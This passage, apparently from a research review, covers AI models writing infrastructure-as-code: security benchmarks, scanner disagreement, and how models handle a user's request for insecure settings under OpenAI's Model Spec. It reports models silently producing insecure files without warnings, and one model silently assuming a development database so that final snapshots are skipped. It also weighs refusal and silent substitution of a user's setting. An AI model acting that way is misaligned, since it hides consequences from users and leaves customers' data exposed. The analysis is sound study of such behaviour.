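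An omission in the code is an exposure only if the cloud provider's default is also unsafe, so some of those omissions were harmless. AWS has encrypted all new buckets by default since January 2023 and has blocked public access to them since April 2023, so a new bucket gets both protections even if the script doesn't mention them. When the researchers gave credit for these defaults, the two older models' score on the storage tool rose from 47% to 60%, and the gap between that score and the one for the database file shrank from 30 points to 17. The bucket still lacked a rule that refuses unencrypted connections, a log of who had read the files, and a few other protections.

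The explanation fits the four tasks, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results and haven't tested it on new tasks. If it is right, the choice of tool affects security as much as the choice of model does. A company could give its engineers a module that makes buckets private and logged by default, and a model that wrote the shortest configuration would then produce a safe one.

### A missing backup and an unreliable scorer

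The defect in the database task came from Opus 5's response to the neutral request. In simplified form, the file worked like this:

```hcl
variable "environment" {
  default = "dev"
}

locals {
  is_prod             = var.environment == "prod"
  skip_final_snapshot = !local.is_prod
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  # other settings omitted
  skip_final_snapshot = local.skip_final_snapshot
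}
```

A final snapshot is a copy that RDS makes just before it deletes a database. The variable `environment` defaults to `dev`, which makes `is_prod` false. The exclamation mark means "not", so `skip_final_snapshot` becomes true. If somebody then destroys the database, RDS deletes it without making a final snapshot.

An engineer may want this for a development database, and the model documented the behaviour. But the default applies to every database unless someone changes it, so an engineer who uses the file in production and forgets to set `environment` loses the final snapshot without any error. The model wrote the file on the assumption that the database was for development, which the user had never claimed.

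The researchers' automatic scorer passed this file because it searched for text patterns, and the file doesn't contain the text `skip_final_snapshot = true`. That value appears only when Terraform evaluates the condition, so a reviewer could have found it in a Terraform plan. The researchers noticed it because, for Opus 5, they checked by hand both the items the scorer had passed and those it had failed.

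The researchers had already measured the pattern scorer's errors on the first 16 outputs, which required 216 judgments. An AI model that was given only the code and the rubric graded the same items by what the code meant. The two graders disagreed on 27 items, and the pattern scorer was stricter on 21 of them. The scorer passed 157 items, the AI grader 172 and the researchers 169. The researchers had mainly rechecked items the scorer had failed, so their total may still include items that it wrongly passed.

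Many of the scorer's mistakes penalised careful engineering. One file set the backup period through a variable with a default of 30 days and a minimum of 7. The scorer only recognised a number on the same line as the setting, so it marked the backups as missing. Another file contained a check that rejects 0.0.0.0/0 as a source of incoming traffic, but the scorer matched that string and reported an open firewall. The researchers didn't test Checkov or any other production scanner, so these error counts apply only to their own tool.

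### Comparing models with people

People also leave protections out of the files they write, so a scanner finding in an AI-written file doesn't show that the model did worse than an engineer would have. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore ran Checkov, Trivy and KICS on files from both. The AI-written files came from the study's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, which has 60 scenarios involving a single service and 40 involving a larger system. Shaw tested nine models, some in more than one reasoning mode, and the resulting 12 model configurations produced 1,196 files. The human-written files were 634 templates from three public collections.

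Shaw compares the files by vulnerability density, which is the number of findings from all three scanners divided by the number of resources that the file declares:

density = findings ÷ declared resources

A file with 12 findings and 4 resources has a density of 3 findings per resource. If we compared only total findings, the models that wrote the least would look the safest. Phi-3, a small model, had the fewest findings in the study because it produced almost no usable infrastructure, but it had the most findings per resource.

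Density falls as files grow. In the human templates, it averaged 4.51 for files with one resource and 1.10 for files with twenty or more. One likely reason is that large files contain many minor resources, such as links between a subnet and its routing table, to which few rules apply. Comparing densities without accounting for file size can therefore show a difference where none exists.

Suppose a person and a model are equally careful. A file with one resource gets 4 findings (a density of 4) and a file with 20 resources gets 20 findings (a density of 1), no matter which of them writes it. The person writes mostly large files and the model mostly small ones.

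| Author | One-resource files (density 4) | Twenty-resource files (density 1) | Average density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 3 | (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.75 |
| Model | 3 | 1 | (4 + 4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4 = 3.25 |

The model's average is almost twice the person's, although their files are identical at each size. Comparing only files of similar size removes the difference. Shaw did this with the real files by sorting them into six size groups.

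After this matching, the AI-written files had 3.5 times the density of the human templates. The ratio ranged from 3.21 to 3.87 across the 12 configurations. It was highest for files with one resource, at 4.9, and between 1.8 and 2.4 for the middle sizes. For the largest files it was 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only the one-resource group has a ratio above 3.5, so it must weigh heavily in the overall figure. It may also contain files that don't belong there, because Shaw's program counted an average of about one resource in the AI-written CloudFormation and Kubernetes files, which Shaw acknowledges is too low. (Kubernetes is a system for running applications across many machines.) If a file has five resources and the program counts one, its density comes out five times too high and it goes into the wrong size group. Shaw warns against comparing file formats for this reason,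 but the same error could have inflated the 4.9 and the 3.5. The error affects up to 240 of the 1,196 files.

The human templates are also an imperfect comparison because they weren't written for the same 100 tasks, and many are teaching examples. A teaching example may omit protections for brevity or include extra ones to show good practice, and Shaw doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

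### Requests that asked for the insecure setting

The 3.5 would not measure insecure defaults even if the count were perfect, because many of the requests asked for insecure settings. One scenario, for example, required a server with a public address and an open SSH port, which administrators use to log in remotely. A scanner will report the open port even though the model was following instructions. The model also couldn't add a warning in its reply, because Shaw's standing instructions were to return only code.

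The first version of the paper described the requests as purely functional. Lokesh Chauhan, a researcher with no previous connection to the project, found from the published data that most were not. Shaw confirmed the error, corrected the paper and classified all 100 scenarios. Shaw counted 52 requests for an insecure state, 33 for a protective one and 15 that only describe a function. Chauhan counted 49, 41 and 10. They agreed on 75 scenarios and differed mostly on complex requests that combine insecure and protective elements, such as a private database behind a public website.

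Only the purely functional requests could show what a model does by default, and the result for them depends on who classified the requests.

| Type of request | Ratio to human templates (Shaw's classification) | Ratio to human templates (Chauhan's classification) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an insecure state | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| Asks for a protective state | 2.39 | 3.38 |
| Describes only a function | 4.01 | 2.50 |
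| All requests | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Requests that didn't mention security produced the worst files under Shaw's classification, worse even than requests for insecure settings, but the best files under Chauhan's. Each figure is based on fewer than 150 files across 12 configurations, so reclassifying a few scenarios can change it a great deal. Shaw concludes that the benchmark can't isolate the models' default behavior and that someone needs to write a larger set of purely functional requests.

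The direction of the overall gap seems more reliable than its size. When Shaw excluded every request for an insecure state, all the configurations still had at least 2.4 times the density of the human templates under either classification.

One of Shaw's results avoids the classification problem because it compares the same model on the same requests. Claude Opus 4.6 had 13.2% fewer findings per resource on the simple tasks when Shaw turned on extended thinking, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers. Telling it to reason step by step made no clear difference. Extended thinking also required a different randomness setting, which could account for part of the change. The model barely used the mode, with only 29 tokens (words or pieces of words) of thinking on a typical simple task, while its whole answer was nearly 900 tokens long.

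### Two scanners, one set of files

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) of the Federal University of Pampa in Brazil did include requests with no security content. They took 17 scenarios from IaC-Eval that involve storage buckets, encryption keys or private networks, and wrote each request at three levels of detail. The first level did not mention security. The second gave general advice, such as to use encryption and block public access. The third listed the scanners' rule numbers and the settings those rules require.

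Seven models answered each request several times, producing up to 170 files per model at each level. The researchers checked the valid files with Checkov and Trivy. The table shows how many files from the three commercial models passed. The percentages refer to the third level.

| Model | Scanner | No security advice | General advice | Scanner rules listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Checkov | 0 | 4 | 31 of 134 (23.1%) |
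| Claude Opus 4 | Trivy | 4 | 105 | 124 of 134 (92.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 of 106 (1.9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trivy | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 (79.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 of 146 (1.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivy | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 (16.4%) |

Without security advice, none of the three models' files passed Checkov and only 11 passed Trivy. A single violation failed the whole file, whereas Vanta gave a file credit for each protection it contained. These low pass rates therefore don't necessarily mean the files were worse than Vanta's database files, which had at least 77% of the protections on the list. Zhang's team reported both kinds of score for the same files, and the two were just as far apart.

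Claude Opus 4's pass rate at the third level depended heavily on the scanner. Of its 134 files, 23.1% passed Checkov and 92.5% passed Trivy. Thirty-one files passed both scanners, 93 passed only Trivy and 10 failed both. No file from any model passed Checkov but failed Trivy.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers defined a pass. They ignored Trivy's low-severity findings but counted every Checkov violation. At the third level, files most often broke the Checkov rules that require event notifications on a bucket and a copy of its contents in a second region. Lacking that copy makes a bucket more vulnerable to a regional outage but no easier for strangers to read. A company that cares mainly about exposure could reasonably accept many of the 93 files, while a bank with strict recovery rules might reject them.

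The choice of scanner also changes how the models compare. With Checkov, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 have similarly low pass rates, 1.9% and 1.4%. With Trivy, Gemini passes almost five times as often as GPT-5.4. The number of GPT-5.4 files that passed Trivy fell from 51 to 24 when the request became more detailed. Vargas and colleagues explain that the detailed requests led the model to write more elaborate arrangements of encrypted logs, with references between resources that Trivy couldn't resolve. Some of those failures may therefore reflect the scanner's limits rather than a missing protection.

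WizardCoder-33B, one of the four small open models in the study, wrote valid Terraform in 77.8% of its attempts, about as often as Gemini, but none of its files in this comparison passed Checkov at any level of advice. *Can Language Models Generate Secure Terraform Code?* (2026), an earlier and smaller benchmark by the same team, tested six models on four S3 scenarios. More detailed requests again produced more secure files, but no model passed every check under any type of request.

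Scanners disagreed less in Shaw's data, where Checkov and KICS each reported about 14,000 findings on the same 1,196 files and Trivy reported about 10,800. Human experts are no more consistent. Shaw asked three cloud security practitioners to rate whether a sample of the scenarios posed a meaningful security decision, and their ratings agreed barely more often than expected by chance. So there is no agreed standard for judging whether a scanner is right, and a pass rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the scanner, its version and the severities they counted.

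### Whether newer models do better

Vendors have since released successors to all the commercial models in these studies. Zhang's results are the most dated, and even Fable 5 and Opus 5, the newest models in Vanta's study, are no longer Anthropic's latest.

| Study | Models tested | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | CloudFormation |
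| Hase and colleagues | GPT-5.1-codex-mini, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini, six open models | Terraform |
| Vargas and colleagues | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, four small open models | Terraform |
| Shaw | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 | Terraform, CloudFormation and two other formats |
| Vanta's researchers | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Terraform and application code |

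In the Brazilian study, the researchers call the model "Claude Opus 4" but list its technical identifier as `claude-opus-4-5`, so they appear to have tested Opus 4.5, a later version.

It is unclear whether the newest models have safer defaults, and comparisons with older models are mixed. In Vanta's study, Opus 5 included more protections than the two older models when the request was neutral. The difference was clearest in the upload handler, where Opus 5 scored 75% and the older models scored 50%. But adding the SOC 2 sentence improved the older models' upload handlers by more than that 25-point gap. In Shaw's study, GPT-5 and the much older GPT-4o both fell within a narrow range of 3.21 to 3.87 times the human baseline.

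Hase's team found that newer models could produce more violations than older ones. GPT-5.1-codex-mini, from November 2025, had 3,440 across its files, compared with 3,056 for GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. But the newer model tends to write more resources, and its violations were less serious, with 253 rated high severity compared with 348 for GPT-4o-mini.

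## What models do when the user asks for an insecure setting

An insecure request names an unsafe setting, so the model has to respond to the user's choice rather than choose a setting itself. About half of the requests in Shaw's benchmark were of this kind, but the models had no opportunity to object.

Suppose the engineer in the running example has no file yet and asks the assistant to write one for a PostgreSQL database with a public address and port 5432 open to 0.0.0.0/0. The engineer again says that this is only the internal test network and that security has signed off.

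### Five possible responses

The assistant can write both settings without a warning, which is silent compliance, or write them with one. It can write something safer, such as a private address and a narrower range, and tell the engineer about the change. It can also ask a question before it writes anything, or refuse. The drawbacks of each response depend on whether, as claimed, the subnets have no route to the internet and the security team approved these settings.

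| Response | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Silent compliance | No cost | Strangers may reach the database, and the engineer has no reason to suspect it |
| Compliance with a warning | A few seconds of reading | The engineer can catch the mistake, but the file stays unsafe until somebody edits it |
| Safer substitute | Usually none, though a client outside the new range can't connect | The database stays closed to strangers, and anyone who relied on open access gets a connection error |
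| Question | A delay | The engineer may find the problem before the file exists |
| Refusal | The engineer has to write the file some other way | The assistant adds no exposure, but the engineer may write the same settings by hand |

The safer substitute costs least when "internal only" is true. The assistant doesn't have to guess the VPC's addresses to write the narrower rule, because Terraform can look them up:

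```hcl
data "aws_vpc" "selected" {
  id = var.vpc_id
}

resource "aws_security_group" "orders_db" {
  name   = "orders-db"
  vpc_id = var.vpc_id

  ingress {
    from_port   = 5432
    to_port     = 5432
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = [data.aws_vpc.selected.cidr_block]
  }
}
```

The `data` block reads the details of an existing VPC without changing it, and `cidr_blocks` now permits only the VPC's main address range. An engineer working from home without a connection to that network would be locked out. The firewall drops the traffic silently, so the engineer would see only a timeout. If the assistant didn't mention the substitution, the engineer could spend an hour debugging.

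If the assistant puts a warning in the chat, the engineer may read it, but a colleague who reviews the pull request sees only the file. If an agent writes and applies the file overnight, there may be nobody to read the warning until the database is running.

With a question, the wording matters. "Are you sure this is internal?" invites a quick yes from an engineer who already believes it. "Which machines need to connect?" produces an answer that the assistant can turn into a firewall rule, and an engineer who can't answer has a reason to find out. The assistant can also build the question into the file:

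```hcl
variable "client_cidr_blocks" {
  type        = list(string)
  description = "Address ranges that may connect to the orders database"
}
```

This variable has no default, so Terraform prompts for a value when the engineer runs it by hand. In an automated pipeline, where nobody can type one, the run stops with an error if the value is missing. The engineer can still enter 0.0.0.0/0, but has to do it deliberately.

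### An Ansible request with six unsafe settings

The novice developer's conversation with ChatGPT, which Firouzi and colleagues use to introduce their study, is an example of silent compliance. The developer wanted an Ansible playbook, a file that lists tasks for Ansible to carry out, and wanted it "ASAP". A playbook that followed the request to the letter could look like this:

```yaml
- hosts: app_servers
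  become: true
  vars:
    admin_user: superadmin
    admin_password: "admin@123"  # TODO: we should remove it later
  tasks:
    - name: Fetch the configuration
      ansible.builtin.get_url:
        url: http://internal-server/config  # Fix: this part needs to change
        dest: /etc/orders/base.conf

    - name: Write the login and network settings
      ansible.builtin.copy:
        dest: /etc/orders/local.conf
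        content: |
          bind_address = 0.0.0.0
          user = {{ admin_user }}
          password_sha1 = {{ admin_password | hash('sha1') }}
```

`hosts` selects the machines, and `become: true` runs every task with administrator rights. The variables hold a user name and password. One task downloads a configuration file, and the other writes the service's settings.

The right response varies among the six problems. An assistant can fix the hard-coded password without asking anyone, because Ansible's Vault feature can encrypt it and the service would work as before. It can also suggest replacing the default administrator with an ordinary account, but it would need to know what the account is for.

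The download uses HTTP, which doesn't encrypt traffic or prove that the server is genuine. The server's name implies that the traffic stays inside the company, which amounts to an "internal only" claim. Anyone who can intercept traffic on that network could still replace the configuration with their own. HTTPS would prevent this, but the assistant would have to ask whether the server supports it.

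Binding the service to 0.0.0.0 is harder to replace because the developer said the service had to be reachable from anywhere, and a narrower setting might prevent that. The assistant could comply and explain the risk, or ask who "anywhere" includes.

The developer also asked ChatGPT to "encrypt it with SHA1". SHA-1 is a hash function, so it can't encrypt anything. It is also fast, which lets an attacker test huge numbers of guesses against a stolen hash. In this playbook the hash would protect very little anyway, because the password appears in plain text a few lines above it. The wording suggests that the developer didn't know what SHA-1 does, and a user in that position won't find out if the assistant simply complies.

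The last problem is the pair of comments. The researchers count comments about known weaknesses as a security smell because an attacker who reads the file learns where to look. This is the most debatable of the six problems, since the same comments remind colleagues to fix the weaknesses. Under a strict reading, an assistant that put its warning in the file, where a reviewer would see it, would be adding a smell.

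ChatGPT mentioned none of this, even when the developer asked it to explain the code. Firouzi's team finds the omission worrying because developers rarely ask about security directly.

### The 89-scenario experiment

One conversation can't show how common silent compliance is, so the researchers tested two models on a larger set of requests. They began with 430 files from GitHub, written for Ansible or for Puppet, another IaC tool. Two people read each file independently, and a professor helped settle the remaining disagreements. They found security smells in 341 of the files and sorted the smells into 89 distinct patterns.

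Two researchers then wrote one request for each pattern. Each request had to invite the weakness without calling it insecure, for example by asking for SHA-1 to protect a password. They gave all 89 requests to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a second round, they asked for "secure" code.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, asked for "secure" code | Gemini | Gemini, asked for "secure" code |
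|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, no warning | 75% | 44% | 56% | 34% |
| Insecure, with a warning | 17% | about 39% | 37% | about 58% |
| Secure | 7% | 17% | 7% | 8% |

The two "about" figures are 100% minus the other outcomes. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of secure files in the second round. Its abstract gives 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini, as in the table, but the main text gives "at most 19%". If 19% is correct for GPT-4o, its share of files with a warning falls to about 37%, a difference of about two of the 89 requests.

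When the prompt didn't include the word "secure", Gemini and GPT-4o wrote equally few secure files, but Gemini attached a warning to about 40% of its insecure files and GPT-4o to about 18%.

Adding the word produced many more warnings but few more secure files. Gemini's share of insecure files without a warning fell by 22 percentage points, while its share of secure files rose by one point, or a single request. GPT-4o improved more, but most of its gain also came from warnings. The extra warnings have some value, because a developer who reads one can ask for a correction.

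In one of the paper's examples, a user pasted part of an existing playbook and asked ChatGPT for new, secure code to start two services and refresh the list of available software. The pasted lines contained `gpgcheck=0`, which makes the machine install software without checking its digital signature. Despite the request for secure code, ChatGPT's answer left signature checking off and didn't mention it. The user never asked for that setting in words, so the insecure part of a request can also come from a file supplied as background.

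The researchers also fault that answer for running every task with administrator rights, a weaker criticism because starting a system service normally requires them. Their standard for a secure file is strict in other ways. They classified 75 of the 341 insecure GitHub files under suspicious comments and 154 under hard-coded secrets, and a leftover comment is far less dangerous than a leaked password. The 89 requests may not split the same way, but a 7% success rate doesn't mean that the other 93% of files would let an attacker in.

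The results also group all warnings together, although a warning that names the open port and explains who could use it is much more useful than a general reminder to check the code before production. The three outcomes don't show how often a model asked a question or refused.

OpenAI and Google have replaced both models several times since the experiment, so its percentages may not reflect what an engineer would see today. Newer models may warn more often or follow detailed instructions more literally. The experiment also can't show whether a reassurance such as "internal only" makes a warning less likely, because only the request for secure code varied.

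### Whether compliance is a mistake

Firouzi's team classifies a file as insecure even when the model wrote exactly what the user specified. Whether the model made an error depends on how much weight the user's choice deserves.

One argument for complying is that the engineer works on the system every day and may know that the subnets have no gateway, while the assistant has only the information in the conversation. Some people also need insecure files. The sample files in KICS's documentation are supposed to fail its rules, and a security teacher may want a vulnerable server for students to attack. An assistant that insisted on fixing these files would be useless for such work.

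OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends following instructions on broader grounds. OpenAI wants models to obey applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society.

This argument is strongest for contested moral questions, but whether a stranger can connect to port 5432 is a question of fact, and an engineer who learns the answer is still just as free to open the port. Respect for autonomy therefore supports complying and adding a warning at least as much as complying silently. It is a stronger objection to refusing the request or substituting a setting that the engineer can't reverse.

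One argument against complying is that the risk falls partly on other people. An engineer can accept a risk on behalf of a company, but the customers whose names and addresses are in the database have no say. The Capital One breach, for example, affected 100 million Americans who had no control over the permissions on the bank's firewall. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed both empowering users and preventing serious harm to "users or others" among its goals, which can conflict when a user asks for an insecure setting.

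The engineer may also lack the authority to accept the risk. "Security has signed off" implies that the decision belonged to the security team. If the team didn't approve these exact settings, following the engineer's instruction may mean overriding them. The assistant can't determine from the message what the team approved, but it can tell the engineer exactly what the sign-off would need to cover.

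A leak also costs far more than a question. Suppose a question takes $10 of the engineer's time and a leak costs $100,000. If asking always exposed a false claim, it would be worthwhile whenever more than one such request in 10,000 would otherwise end in a leak. If asking exposed only one false claim in ten, the threshold would rise to one in 1,000. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out that people tend to ignore questions they see too often. It also treats all costs alike, although the engineer bears the $10 and customers may bear much of the $100,000.

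How the two models in the experiment compare depends on how this dispute is resolved. If only a secure file counts as a good response, GPT-4o and Gemini tie at 7%. If an insecure file with a warning also counts, because it lets the user make an informed choice, GPT-4o scores 24% and Gemini 44%.

User authority is a weaker excuse for the models' behavior in the second round. A user who asks for "secure" code that uses SHA-1 has given conflicting instructions, and "secure" expresses the broader aim. A model follows that aim if it replaces SHA-1 and explains why. If it keeps SHA-1 without mentioning the conflict, it ignores the request for security, as GPT-4o and Gemini did when they produced insecure files without a warning in 44% and 34% of cases.

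### OpenAI's rules for instructions, assumptions and warnings

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its GPT models should behave. The company released a new version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI wrote in the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that more capable models need to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

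The Spec arranges instructions in a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by both. An engineer who asks for a firewall rule is therefore entitled to direct the work unless the request crosses one of those boundaries.

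The model may also infer what the user would like from earlier conversations or files. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the new rules in OpenAI's Model Spec never let such a guess outrank an explicit instruction from someone at the same level or higher. A model that remembers an engineer's preference for private databases should still follow that engineer's explicit request for a public one.

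OpenAI also expects the model to raise concerns. Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that instructs GPT to look beyond the user's immediate wish and consider how they would react to new facts, "overlooked consequences" or a chance to reflect. For example, GPT can point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. Mowshowitz concludes that the model should warn people who are being foolish but let them go ahead.

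The rule on assumptions applies to unverified context. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently. KIberblick describes the Spec's example of an agent that pays bills automatically. If a supplier's bank details have changed, the agent checks with the user before paying, even though it already has permission to pay bills.

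The new version also says that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless somebody explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. An agent should therefore still be careful when a request contains the word "test". Mowshowitz finds it strange that OpenAI mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action are at least as real. In the running example, the open port is a direct effect because the engineer asked for it, while the access it gives to strangers is a side effect.

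### Applying the rules to the orders database

None of OpenAI's rules mentions firewalls, but together they rule out some of the five responses. One is silent compliance, because the engineer may have overlooked a consequence. The request contains a clear sign of this, since an internal database doesn't need a public address. Another is substituting a different setting without telling the engineer, because that replaces an explicit instruction with the model's own preference and misleads the engineer about what the file contains.

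There is little reason to refuse, either. Opening a database port is legal and common, and the engineer may be right about the network. Refusing would be easier to justify if the engineer said the database held customers' records and the security team had forbidden public access, because opening the port would then put those customers at risk and bypass the security team.

The remaining options are to warn the user, ask a question, or openly offer a safer version. If the assistant only writes the file, a warning is probably enough, because a person still has to read the file and run Terraform. It could write the two settings, warn that they would open the database to the whole internet if the subnets have a gateway, and include the narrower rule as an alternative.

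An agent that can run `terraform apply`, like the agent that pays bills, has general permission to act but may receive a request with a detail that doesn't fit the rest. Such a detail, whether a changed bank account or a public address, doesn't prove fraud or an exposed network. But it is easy to check beforehand, and a problem found only afterwards may do serious damage. OpenAI's rules therefore favour asking the user before applying the change, for example whether the database needs to accept connections from outside the VPC.

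Even with the sign-off, the agent still needs to ask why an internal database needs a public address, because the sign-off doesn't explain that. If the engineer replies that a supplier has to connect from outside and that the security team approved exactly this rule, the contradiction is resolved and the agent has an explicit, informed instruction. However, 0.0.0.0/0 still allows far more addresses than one supplier needs.

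Another reader could interpret the rules differently here and reach a different result. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The bill-paying example has this weakness, because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and almost anyone would check them. The orders database is harder, because engineers open ports on test networks every day, usually without harm. A model that asked about every such port would obey the rule on assumptions but irritate its users. The rules don't specify how likely a mistake must be before a question is worthwhile.

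Users can also waive some protections. In the new version, OpenAI lowered the principle on controlling side effects to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz reports that a Claude Opus model analyzed the change and found that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. An engineer who writes "I know this exposes the database to the internet, and I want it anyway" explicitly accepts a consequence, which gives an assistant much less reason to object than "This is only a test network", which only describes the surroundings.

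Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach leaves more of a case like this one to the model's judgment. Good character also seems incompatible with silent compliance, since most people would expect a conscientious engineer to mention an open database port before helping a colleague deploy the configuration. But good character doesn't determine whether the model can give a warning and proceed or should wait for an answer.

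### How closely models follow published rules

A model trained on a company's published rules may still not follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether 16 models from six developers follow their developers' published rules. It took more than 100 statements from those rules, generated prompts to test each one, and used AI models to judge whether the answers complied. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The judges included the developers' own models, on the reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when judged by that company's own model. This is a low bar, because a judge may miss the same problems as the model it grades. If neither detects that a public address contradicts "internal only", the judge could pass an answer that never mentions the contradiction.

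## How models review a configuration, and what a user's claim changes

An assistant that writes an open port without comment may still flag the same port when asked to review the file. A user's claim, such as "internal only", could change that review. To measure the change, researchers first need to know how well models review files when the user makes no claim.

### Reviews without a claim

Firouzi and colleagues ran two detection experiments with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same models they gave the 89 insecure requests. For the first, they read 2,569 posts about Ansible and Puppet on the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow and kept 169 code snippets that contained a security smell. For the second, they used all 430 of their GitHub files, including the 89 that had no smell.

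Each model reviewed the code with two prompts. The general prompt was an instruction to act as a security expert and "analyze the code from a security perspective". The guided prompt listed steps: identify the IaC tool, list the security smells its files can contain, then check the code for each one. It also included an instruction to check the comments.

| Share of smells found | GPT-4o, general | GPT-4o, guided | Gemini, general | Gemini, guided |
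|---|---|---|---|---|
| 169 Stack Overflow snippets | 80% | 88% | 71% | 78% |
| 341 insecure GitHub files | 42% | about 90% | 51% | about 67% |

With the general prompt, both models did much worse on GitHub files than on Stack Overflow snippets. The researchers point out that the snippets are short and simplified, while real project files are full of variables and other settings. The files in a pull request are more like the GitHub files.

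The percentages in the table measure recall, the share of real problems that a reviewer finds. Recall alone rewards a reviewer for flagging everything, so researchers also report precision, the share of the reviewer's reports that are correct. F1 combines the two:

recall = correct reports ÷ real problems

precision = correct reports ÷ all reports

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

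Suppose some files contain 100 problems, and a model reports 60 problems, of which 48 are real. Its recall is 48%, its precision is 80% and its F1 is 60%. F1 is closer to the lower of recall and precision, so a model can't get a high score by reporting everything or almost nothing.

With the general prompt, at least 85% of each model's reports on GitHub files were correct, so the models erred mainly by missing problems. The guided prompt raised GPT-4o's F1 from 58% to 89% and Gemini's from 66% to 74%.

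The paper's detailed results imply that GPT-4o found about 160 more smells with the guided prompt than with the general one, and that about 145 of these were hard-coded secrets or suspicious comments. It found 7 of the 75 suspicious comments with the general prompt and 72 with the guided prompt, which mentioned comments explicitly. For the other six kinds of smell, its recall rose only from about 68% to 81%.

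The guided prompt made both models worse at spotting excess administrator rights. Across the five Ansible files with this smell, GPT-4o's correct reports fell from two to one, and Gemini's from five to one. Both models also raised more false alarms. With the guided prompt, only one of GPT-4o's 15 reports of excess rights was correct. Only nine GitHub files had this smell, too few to prove much, but the Stack Overflow snippets showed the same pattern. Of the 19 snippets with excess rights, GPT-4o found 12 with the general prompt and 7 with the guided one, while Gemini found 11 with the general prompt and 9 with the guided one.

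Gemini found 16 of the 27 Ansible files that used unencrypted HTTP when given the general prompt, but none when given the guided prompt. The researchers don't discuss this larger drop, and its cause is unclear because Gemini did slightly better on Stack Overflow with the guided prompt. A detailed checklist can therefore raise a model's average score while making the model miss a problem it used to catch.

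### Models compared with scanners

*IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) compared Claude-4 with GLITCH, a rule-based scanner, on 80 Puppet files that three experts had labelled. GLITCH found 94% of the security smells, but only 42% of its reports were correct. Even though its prompt contained GLITCH's rules, Claude-4 found 62% of the smells, and 50% of its reports were correct.

GLITCH reported a hard-coded secret in a file that gave the variable `db_user` the default value `ironic`, because the name contained "user" and the value was plain text. The value was an ordinary database username. False alarms like this one kept precision low, so Mei and Fu let GLITCH search first and trained a small language model to discard its false alarms. The combination reached an F1 of 83% on a larger test with Puppet, Ansible and Chef files, higher than any scanner or large model they tried alone.

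The most direct comparison for Terraform is a master's thesis, *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection* (Bin Bari, 2026). Bin Bari tested three scanners and four models on AWS files containing 86 known misconfigurations. Each model reviewed the files once with instructions alone and once with similar labelled examples added to the prompt.

| Reviewer | Found, out of 86 | Precision |
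|---|---|---|
| Tfsec | 79 | 49% |
| Checkov | 75 | 39% |
| Terrascan | 45 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78, or 82 with examples | 39%, or 41% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44, or 74 with examples | 32%, or 31% |
| o4-mini | 65, or 53 with examples | 40%, or 42% |
| Devstral 2 | 47, or 58 with examples | 28%, or 34% |

Sonnet 4.6 found slightly more misconfigurations than the best scanner, but only when it had examples, and more than half of its reports were wrong according to the answer key. The key may have favored Tfsec because it used rule numbers from a database run by Aqua Security, the company behind Tfsec. Tfsec and Sonnet 4.6 did equally well at finding security groups open to 0.0.0.0/0, the fault in the running example. The models did better on problems that depend on context. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 caught a hard-coded test environment and a subnet that gave out public addresses, both of which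 Bin Bari says all three scanners missed.

A good model can therefore find most misconfigurations in a Terraform file when nobody claims the file is safe. None of these experiments tested the effect of such a claim.

### Three ways a claim can change a verdict

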